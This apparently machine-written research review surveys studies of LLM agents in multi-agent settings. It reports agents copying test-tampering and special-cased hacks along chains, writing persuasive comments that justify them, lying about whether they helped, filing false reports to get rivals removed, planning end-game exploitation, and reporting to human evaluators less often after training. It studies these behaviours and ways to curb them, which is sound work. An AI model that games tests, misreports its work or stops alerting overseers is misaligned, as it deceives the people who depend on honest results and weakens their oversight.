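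Suppose an agent sees five programs and, when one of them is a hack, has a 4% chance of copying it, so that kθ₁ is 0.2. On easy tasks where it passes 80% of the time, R is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a 1% share of hacks falls to about 0.25% and then 0.06%. On hard tasks where it passes 10% of the time, R is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the share rises to about 2% and then 4%. The agent is equally willing to hack in both cases, but on hard tasks fewer honest programs pass and dilute the hacks. With Vaid's faulty tests no honest program can pass, so if a chain handed on only passing work, all of that work would be hacks.

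The theorem assumes that agents never hack without an example, which wasn't true of Vaid's agents. It also assumes that agents respond in the same way at every step, which wasn't true in the chains that grew. In those chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to add comments that justified ending the tests early, and an AI judge found that these comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 on hard tasks (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacks carried such comments, and below 1 when they didn't.

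Nobody trained Gemini to write persuasive excuses. They probably emerged because an excuse that persuades one agent is more likely to reach the next. Winning sales pitches shaped what El and Zou's models learned in a similar way. The later programs also hid the trick inside normal-looking code. After six steps, ten examples led Qwen3-235B to hack 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% when the examples were the Gemma source's own programs.

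Diluting the hacks can reverse their growth. If a fraction π of the candidate programs are honest solutions from elsewhere, the formula becomes

R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π).

In the hard-task example, if honest solutions made up 10% of the candidates, R would fall from 2 to 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95. For the Gemini chains, Hu and colleagues predicted a turning point of about 53% honest solutions. Hacking grew when they added no honest solutions, persisted when these made up 36% of candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results support the theorem well, though they come from three runs of each chain with one model.

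### Who gets the work, and what review costs

Hacking can affect a group even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had a manager agent assign each task to one of four coders after seeing their past programs and how often these had passed. Several of the manager models chose the hacking coder more often than an honest version of the same model, because its pass record looked better. A hacking agent can therefore earn a good reputation from a faulty proxy, as vote farmers could on Moltbook. It then gets more work, so other agents see more of its code.

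A similar problem arises when one agent combines the work of several. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack as the team's final answer 42.7% of the time when the Gemma source's program passed the tests and none of the three honest candidates did. It never submitted a hack when at least one honest candidate also passed.

Hu and colleagues found that every form of review they tried helped. Asking coders to check whether their own program really solved the problem reduced hacking for every model, though most models still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks. But most reviewers let more hacks through when they knew that a program had passed the tests, so it may be better not to tell them.

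The cost was that reviewers also rejected honest work, and this was true even of those that let almost no hacks through. The theorem shows why that is more than a nuisance. If a reviewer accepts a share a_H of hacks and a share a_N of other passing programs, R becomes

R × a_H/a_N.

Suppose R is 3.40. A reviewer that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other programs lowers it to about 0.76, so hacking dies out. A stricter reviewer that accepts 10% of hacks and 30% of other programs lowers it only to 1.13, so hacking still grows. The stricter reviewer catches more hacks, but it also rejects too many of the honest solutions that would have diluted the hacks it misses.

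### Why the studies rank models differently

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the most frequent copiers in Hu and colleagues' study and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all on its first attempts. The results differ partly because the models differ. Claude Opus 5, which came between the two Claude models, hacked in 17.4% of cases, compared with 84.9% for Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's newer training may have reduced the problem.

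The instructions also differed, since Vaid's agents had a clear rule and an approved way to give up, while Hu and colleagues' agents had neither. Zhong and colleagues found that such details greatly affect cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On a harder set, letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut it from 54% to 9%. That option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less, so a change in the prompt can reverse which of two models cheats more.

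Models also differ in how they tend to cheat. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods and tended to use special answers when a single expected value was wrong. Hu and colleagues' sources interfered with the testing system, which is closer to what the older Claude models already did. Vaid's faulty tests encouraged special answers. Each study's example may therefore have suited one developer's models better than the other's.

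The results could also depend on how cheating was counted. Hu and colleagues didn't count programs that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem, so a strong programmer could copy the tampering and still have a low cheating score.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) compared recent models from both developers in the same experiment. It gave 420 teams of three agents problems with a faulty test and told them they had already failed three times. A scripted fourth teammate then said it had cheated, said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing. The instructions banned editing the tests but not writing special answers. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the faulty test pass, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the teammate said.

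None of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents read the teammate's message, so they weren't following a bad example, and 86% had written the special answer by the time they first ran the tests. The teammate's behavior affected DeepSeek V4 Pro most. It cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Across all models, the differences were much smaller (62.9%, 66.2% and 55.7%, respectively), because several models had almost no room to change. An owner choosing agents for a team therefore needs to know how each one responds to its teammates as well as how often it cheats.

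### Permission or imitation?

An accepted cheat may lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that the group tolerates it (permission) or by giving them working code to copy (imitation). Vaid favours the permission explanation but accepts that imitation may also play a part. Three of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

| What the agent saw | Nothing about acceptance | Told what gets accepted |
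|---|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat | 64% | 96% |

The top row supports the permission explanation, since these agents had no example to imitate. But seeing an unlabelled cheat had an even larger effect than reading the sentence about acceptance, which is hard to explain by permission alone. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate experiments and the 44% is for agents working alone.

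An unlabelled cheat in a teammate's code shows an agent both how to cheat and that its teammates do it. Vaid came closer to isolating the effect of knowing the method by giving single agents a working cheat with no author, which raised cheating only from 4 to 12 of 60 agents. Telling agents that the code came from a teammate and had been accepted made no further difference, which is evidence against the explanation that agents copy cheats because they seem permitted. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often than cheats written by the experimenter (48 of 84 compared with 11 of 84), so the quality or style of the example matters too, which neither explanation covers.

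Agents that copied an accepted cheat often cited its acceptance as the reason in their written reasoning. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its behaviour. Vaid also looked for an internal pattern in a small Llama model that appeared when the model had explicit permission to cheat. The pattern was somewhat stronger when the cheat was labelled "accepted" than when it had no label, but the uncertainty ranges of the two measurements overlapped.

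Ozer and colleagues provide better evidence that agents respond to what a group allows. The honest teammate's message contained no method for cheating, yet it reduced DeepSeek's cheating by 33 percentage points. Agents also repeated the cheating teammate's excuse. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice after hearing the teammate do so, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some referred to a "team norm", although they had just joined the team and had heard from only one member. In a real case, agents on the message board that OpenAI's agents found also cited their peers as a reason.

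A third possibility is that agents treat the system's acceptance of a special answer as a clue to what the owner wants. If the instructions and a test disagree, either could be wrong, and acceptance of the special answer suggests that the test is right. Vaid found that a note stating that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's copying from 86% to 44%. A header stating that the record was for information only, which should have removed any sense of permission, cut it only to 80%. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a wrong guess about which instruction counts, although the rule against special answers was clear.

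If permission were the only reason cheating spread, correcting the label would be enough, but preventing imitation would require hiding the code from other agents. Since both seem to matter, an owner should check work with hidden tests before accepting it, remove the cheats that fail them, and state plainly when a test is wrong.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

A "rejected" label is a very mild form of disapproval. In Vaid's experiments, it didn't take points from agents, exclude them or carry over to another task. It also didn't single out cheats, because the software rejected every correct program for failing the faulty test. An agent that expected rejection either way had little reason to prefer honest work.

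The label had some effect even though these agents had nothing to lose, so it must have worked as information about what the system would tolerate. The same is true of the line about the audit, which reported a penalty for a teammate when the agent reading it faced none. Disapproval can thus restrain some agents even when they face no penalty themselves, but 68% still copied the cheat after reading that its author had been penalised.

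News of a penalty had a stronger effect in a different setting. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose suppliers for a company under an environmental regulation that favoured expensive, certified ones. When the prompt described a small fine and said getting caught was unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time. When the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined, this rose to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit reliably lowered compliance in only two models.

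In that test, an agent could reason that its own company might be next. Vaid's line about the audit did not suggest this, which may be why it had less effect, though the tasks and models also differed. In both studies, the agents read about penalties but never received one.

Stating a penalty can also reduce compliance. When the regulation was a command with no stated penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When Okamoto and colleagues added the small, unlikely fine, it obeyed only 34% of the time. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The fine was also $2,400 but unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. The model seems to have treated the fine as a price. When the fine was large and likely, the model always obeyed.

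Telling agents they were being watched, without stating any consequence, did little to restrain them. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would read the team chat, where the rules forbade agents from discussing their tasks. The share that broke this rule rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages pointed out the faulty test, and several were addressed to the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone who could help. Testing whether a real penalty would restrain agents more than the mention of an auditor requires an experiment that takes something away from those that break the rules, as Ye and Steinhardt's later one did.

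## Experiments that add reputation, gossip and contracts

An agent with a bad reputation can lose future partners. To test whether this restrains agents, researchers have run the same game with and without a way for agents to learn how the others have behaved.

### Choosing partners by reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet. Their experiments had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some inclined to help the group and others to look after themselves. The agents started with no links to one another. After two agents dealt with each other, RepuNet took them through four steps:

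1. Each agent wrote a short judgement of the other and gave it a score from −1 to 1, taking any earlier judgement into account.
2. Each updated its "self-reputation", an estimate of how others saw it.
3. Each decided whether to make, keep or cut a link to the other, which affected whom it would deal with later.
4. An agent with strong feelings about the encounter could gossip about its partner. A listener then revised its own judgement of that partner and could cut a link, but it couldn't link to an agent it had never met.

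No formula calculated the scores. The language model made every judgement in response to a prompt.

Ren and colleagues used three social dilemmas. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could divide it as agreed or break the agreement. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

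| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added very little once agents kept their own judgements of one another. Ren and colleagues mapped one run per game. In those runs, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut their links to exploiters. This excluded exploiters without a vote and left them fewer cooperators to exploit.

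RepuNet gives agents a record of their partners and a reason to drop the bad ones, but it also prompts them to think about how others see them. That prompt might increase cooperation even if agents couldn't cut links. Having agents write the same judgements but always meet random partners would show how much the prompt contributes.

### Gossip in place of a central score

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, made cooperation harder by telling every agent to maximise its own long-term reward and never letting the same two agents meet twice. In their main game, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5, and agents alternate between the two roles. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones: praise, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. Later donors read the messages and decide for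 themselves who deserves help.

An agent that helps loses 1 point now and can gain 5 points in the next round. If the agent values a point in the next round at γ times a point now, the gain can make up for the loss only when γ is at least 0.2 (5γ ≥ 1). Zhu and colleagues tested agents with γ at 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows how often seven of their eight models chose to help.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
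|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

Gossip increased helping in every model. The models that reason at length before answering tended to stop helping when it no longer benefited them. When the game had a known last round, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players. GPT-4o mini kept helping even when doing so could only leave it worse off.

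Almost all messages about helpful donors were praise. When a donor refused, reasoning models criticised it about three-quarters of the time, while chat models posted a neutral message about as often. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told agents what the digits meant, and even then several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

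Agents sometimes praised a donor that had refused to help, or criticised one that had helped. In a version where donors could report on their own conduct, strong reasoning models were mostly honest, but weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had helped. Lying lowered their earnings in the long run. Recipients had little reason to lie about a donor they would never meet again, whereas sellers who compete for the same customers have much more to gain from a false message.

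### Four remedies in the same games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the games and models fixed and changed only the remedy. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, played four social dilemmas in every combination and were told to maximise their own points.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The remedies work as follows:

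- **Repetition:** The same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time. By the repeated-game condition, cooperation can be stable if that chance is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%.
- **Reputation:** Players get a random new partner each round and see what that partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** A player can let a mediator choose for it. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate, but defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each, while a player who stays out and defects against one who delegates gets only 1.
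- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments. Suppose a defector has to pay 2 points to a partner who cooperated. Cooperating then brings 2 points whatever the partner does, and defecting brings 1.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four remedies can make cooperation stable in these games. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that another round is likely enough. In practice, the results were very different. On their scale, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replace the others.

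| Remedy | Equal mix of models | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |

The proof shows that a stable cooperative arrangement exists, but agents still have to find it. Under the example contract, an agent only has to see that 2 is more than 1, whereas under reputation it has to guess how strangers will interpret its record and whether they will reward good behavior. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that remedies differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a remedy changes and act on it. Agents' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players 58% of the time under reputation,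 far more often than under any other remedy. This may also explain why showing agents more history made things worse.

A more basic problem is that the agents did not reward cooperation under reputation. They punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which gave an agent little reason to build a good one.

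Contracts also had practical advantages. One good proposal was often enough for a whole group, so weaker models could benefit from a stronger model's idea. The game also collected every payment automatically, but agents with different owners would need someone to enforce their contracts. Tewolde warns that the ranking compares particular versions of each remedy. For example, agents could vote on a contract but had no way to agree on what counted as a bad record.

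Reputation may have done so much better in RepuNet than in *CoopEval* partly because RepuNet's agents recorded written judgements of one another and could punish an exploiter by cutting a link. In *CoopEval*, an agent matched with a known defector could punish it only by defecting too, which damaged its own record.

### Reviews and deposits in markets

Markets can also rely on reviews. *House Rules* (2026) tested agents that played in a poker tournament, traded code and talked in a public chat. With the same cooperative prompt, removing public reviews cut the average number of purchases in three hours from 12.2 to 2.5. Making code free for buyers, while sellers still got paid, raised the average from 12.2 to 32.0.

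Reviews clearly encouraged trade, but the number of purchases doesn't measure whether sellers became more honest or whether the code was good. Buyers may simply have been unwilling to buy unreviewed code.

The scoring rule also affected how the agents played. In poker, "laddering" means moving up the places by outlasting other players instead of trying to win their chips. When agents were scored by finishing place, 19 of 291 results showed extreme laddering, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. When agents could see which model family each player belonged to, one invited others of its own family to coordinate, but none replied. This is very weak evidence that visible identities lead to collusion.

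In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents sell goods whose quality buyers could check only after paying. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 for passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. Buyers could rate sellers, but false claims still affected about 13% of sales.

In another version, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 a seller earns honestly once p is above 25%. With deposits available, only about 3% of sales involved false claims, and both buyers and sellers were better off. But when Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about a price war, the two versions had similar numbers of sales with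 false claims.

### Concern for standing or for points

In all these experiments, a good reputation could later bring an agent more points or better partners, and the prompts explained how the game worked. An agent could therefore cooperate because it had worked out that cooperating would benefit it, without caring about its reputation in general.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of different values of γ, the weight on future points, is the best evidence on this. The public messages and the chance of criticism stayed the same, but o4-mini helped 97% of the time when a good reputation was worth having and 1% of the time when it wasn't. This fits calculation much better than concern for standing. People can behave similarly, as the students in Milinski and colleagues' experiment did once their reputations were no longer useful.

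GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this explanation, since it helped even when helping lowered its own payoff. RepuNet's main experiments used the same model, so they can't show that its agents cooperated because they had worked out the payoffs. The agents may have been responding to prompts about reputation, or to the praise and criticism themselves.

In their written reasoning, the agents in *CoopEval* mostly cited their own payoff and the strategically stable choice, and almost never social norms. This is unsurprising, because they were told to maximise their own points. But their reasoning does show that they could see why a selfish player might cooperate.

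An agent that behaves well only out of calculation may be good enough for its owner until the last round. Before the sellers in their experiment acted, Lei and colleagues asked them about their plans, and every seller's answers showed an intention to take advantage of the end of the game. The questions may have given some sellers the idea, and sellers may not carry out their plans.

These results are still strong evidence that a lack of penalties matters when agents lose something by cooperating. In *CoopEval*, the newer models defected almost every time without a remedy, and contracts recovered about 80% of what full cooperation would have earned. Incentives seemed to matter less in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where agents lost nothing by helping.

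### New names and false praise

In Lei and colleagues' market with only ratings, 63% of the sellers' answers about starting again showed an intention to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested whether buyers could cope with such sellers. Twelve agents tried to buy used cars from 12 sellers. One deceiver ran 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers under separate names and advertised poor cars as better ones. Whenever the rating of one of its names fell below 0.3, a new name rated 0.8 replaced it.

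Buyers avoided most of the bad cars. The deceiver earned less than 5% of sales revenue with 3 false names and between 10% and 17% with 9, depending on the buyers' model. But buyers made fewer bids, about 6 per round instead of 10. The deceiver's names had ratings of around 0.4 to 0.5, far below the honest sellers', yet buyers didn't use this difference consistently. With 6 false names, telling buyers to check whether the price, description and rating fitted together cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%.

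The deceiver changed names under a fixed rule, so this experiment tested the buyers' defences but not whether an agent would choose to change its name. Newcomers also started with a very generous rating of 0.8.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show in a mathematical model that a good reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because it brings in more business to steal from. Suppose an established agent earns $100 a day, but would earn only $40 a day for its first 30 days under a new name. Starting again costs it 30 × 60 = $1,800, so a selfish agent will cheat if it can take more than that at once. Requiring a deposit increases what the agent would lose by cheating, but also makes honest work more expensive.

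False praise causes a different problem because it makes the record unreliable. Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip in their energy-saving game was positive, which they contrast with human gossip. The praise may have been accurate, though, since about 85% of the agents were cooperating by the end.

Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience. A real system may face far more than two liars. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 59% to 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains it studied. The median cost of posting a rating was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. On two of the blockchains, more than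 three-quarters of the rated agents had no valid reviews left after the researchers removed reviews from suspicious accounts.

One remedy is to make false praise expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead of reviews, and counts only payments that connect a seller to businesses the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. An honest new seller with no such connections would presumably also struggle to get a rating.

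## Experiments that add punishment, reporting and removal

A bad reputation harms an agent only if others later act on it. Punishment and removal take effect immediately, but someone has to impose them on the right agent.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group with penalties, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project. The project multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the members. Members of one group then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token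 spent on punishment took 3 away. Agents saw what everyone had done, but their names changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens is therefore about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. One punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18 tokens, more than the agent gained by free-riding. Rewarding a contributor enough to have the same effect would take 16 tokens every round, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as it deters free-riding.

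| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
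| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People mostly punished, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. Rewards therefore make sense among agents that contribute anyway, but they are an expensive defence against a determined free-rider.

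The reasoning models contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent explained that it would give nothing because the group it had chosen had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". The prompts didn't give agents a goal, so the goal of maximising its own payoff came from the model.

These results don't show that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The models differ in other ways, and o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and all the models are now old. The experiment also can't show whether penalties raise contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and still tended to contribute a fixed amount of about 10 tokens.

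### Does punishment raise contributions?

A fairer test gives the same model the option to punish in some games and not in others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with small open models in a game much like Fehr and Gächter's, in which people contributed more when they could punish. Four of the nine models with usable results contributed less in the final round when they could punish than when they couldn't. For one model, the difference was about half of what it had to give. The models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest drops. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

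Some of these models had little room to improve. Gemma 2 agents were already contributing 99% of their points by the last round without punishment, so the option to punish could lower contributions but barely raise them. Falling contributions may also have led agents to spend more on punishment, rather than the reverse.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar result in six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20. This may be partly because agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment.

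These agents apparently didn't punish cooperators out of revenge, as people often do. How much an agent punished in one round was almost unrelated to whether it had been punished in the round before. At two model sizes, agents targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model targeted low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly. Teo warns that the choice of targets changed a lot with the wording of the prompt, and that the software counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment.

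Other models have responded to punishment much as people do. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents used punishment in every run, and final contributions were always higher than in games without it. Contributions stayed high after the initial punishment even though no agent punished again, as expected if the threat of punishment was working.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model at successive stages of training for teamwork. Contributions peaked at 81% and later fell to 31% without punishment, but stayed between 94% and 97% with a punishment stage. The effect of the same penalty therefore depends heavily on the model, so an owner would have to test it on the agents that will face it.

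### Agents that won't punish or report

Agents that write their own rules may leave out costly punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed rules and voted on them. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another, although at least one group adopted a 5% penalty for low contributions. A separate program that tried many sets of rules and kept the most successful found costly punishment. Its rules for a public goods game were to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who didn't.

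With contributions multiplied by 1.5, groups with these imposed rules scored 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and harm. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups without rules scored 0.33. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every 10 tokens contributed became 7.5. The imposed rules still required full contributions, and enforcement made agents comply even though contributing now reduced the group's total. These groups scored lowest, at 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for groups without rules.

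*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit in general. A rule has to treat two situations alike if the information it uses is the same in both. If the best action differs between them, and no available rule makes the best action stable in both, selfish agents will sometimes fall short of the best result whatever the penalties. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its practical importance depends on how often they hold. Agents that also give weight to the group's total payoff can avoid this shortfall, because they have a reason to do what the rule fails to require. However, selfish agents can exploit them unless each agent can check what the others value.

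Votes to remove a member depend on how the proposal describes the removal. In Rehm's fishery, agents were less willing to approve a law that removed someone than a matched harmless law. Postponing the removal eliminated 84% of that reluctance. Agents approved their own delayed removal as readily as a stranger's, unless the ballot named the member at risk. Voters could already read in the ballot summary that the law would remove agents, so they seem to have overlooked who would be affected rather than what the law did.

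Penalties that rely on reports also fail if nobody reports. Zarov and colleagues put their agents in a simulated cyberattack where scripted peers pressed them to join in. None took part at any stage of training, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluations team fell from 77% early in training to 20%, and later to almost zero. In another scenario about an unsafe product, reports to a regulator fell and then recovered. Training had rewarded agents for their team's results and never for telling outsiders about a problem. Zarov and colleagues suspect this caused the decline in reporting, but they didn't test it.

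### When false reports pay

Ye and Steinhardt studied the opposite problem, agents that report too readily. They built three arenas, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- **Marketing:** Each agent advertises a product. In every round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- **Chatbot service:** Two agents answer the same request, and the one that wins more votes from five simulated users earns 1 point.
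- **Fishery:** Agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 a round and is rewarded for its catch.

The agents had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent could report another and give a reason. Removed agents earned nothing for the rest of the run. The remaining agents saw who had been removed but not who had reported them.

Half the agents in each run were meant to comply and half were not. To create the noncompliant agents, Ye and Steinhardt trained some on bad advice and insecure code, and gave others prompts that ranged from a call to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to get rivals removed with false reports. Although the training did not cover reporting, the trained agents filed far more false reports than the compliant agents did in the marketing and chatbot arenas.

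In the marketing arena, the 16 agents receive an average of at most 4 votes each. Removing any agent raises that maximum to about 4.3 for the rest, whether or not the removed agent had broken a rule. A false report therefore benefits the reporter as much as an accurate one. One agent, reporting the seller of a similar product, reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In the fishery, a rival that takes 100 fish a round reduces the stock ten times as much as one that takes 10. The stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, when 1,500 remain after the harvest (0.3 × 1,500 × (1 − 1,500/3,000) = 225), so three agents that each take 100 are enough to shrink it. Even a selfish agent therefore gains most by reporting the heaviest fishers, who are also the most likely to be breaking the sustainability rule. The trained bad agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate.

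Better information may also have helped, because fishery agents saw everyone's catch, while marketing agents saw only the most popular posts. But fishery agents with aggressive prompts saw the same catches and still filed many false reports, so information alone doesn't produce honest reports.

The agents may not have calculated their gains carefully. Removing one of 64 marketing agents raises the average for the rest from 1 vote to only about 1.02. The gain is much larger in a group of 16, yet agents filed false reports at about the same rate in both groups. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worth filing whenever they are possible, or that the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust.

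The simplest rule removed every agent that anyone reported. Against the trained bad agents, it removed compliant agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers in the marketing and chatbot arenas. In the fishery, agents with the aggressive prompt filed so many false reports that the rule removed most of the group within three rounds.

### Keeping score of the reporters

In a version called Checked, a very small language model checks each report by reading the target's last three rounds of actions, and removes the target only if the violation is clear. Checked did at least as well as the simple rule in all 12 combinations of arena and type of bad agent. But every report required a check, and an agent that filed a false report could file another the next round without penalty.

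Another version, Backfire, removes the reporter when a report fails the check. This stops liars quickly but also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

RepVote instead gives each agent a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its score is added to the target's suspicion total, and the checker runs a check once that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while a discredited agent needs others to report the same target. However, liars can regain trust. An agent that files two true reports for every false one keeps a score of 2/3 indefinitely.

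EscRepVote closes this gap by increasing the penalty with each false report. The first false report adds 3 to the denominator instead of 1, the second adds 6, and the third adds 9. The table shows the results for an agent that alternates between false and true reports, assuming that other agents report the same targets so that every report gets checked.

| After round | Report | RepVote score | EscRepVote score |
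|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 1 | False | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2 | True | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 3 | False | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| 4 | True | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| 5 | False | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/23 = 0.17 |

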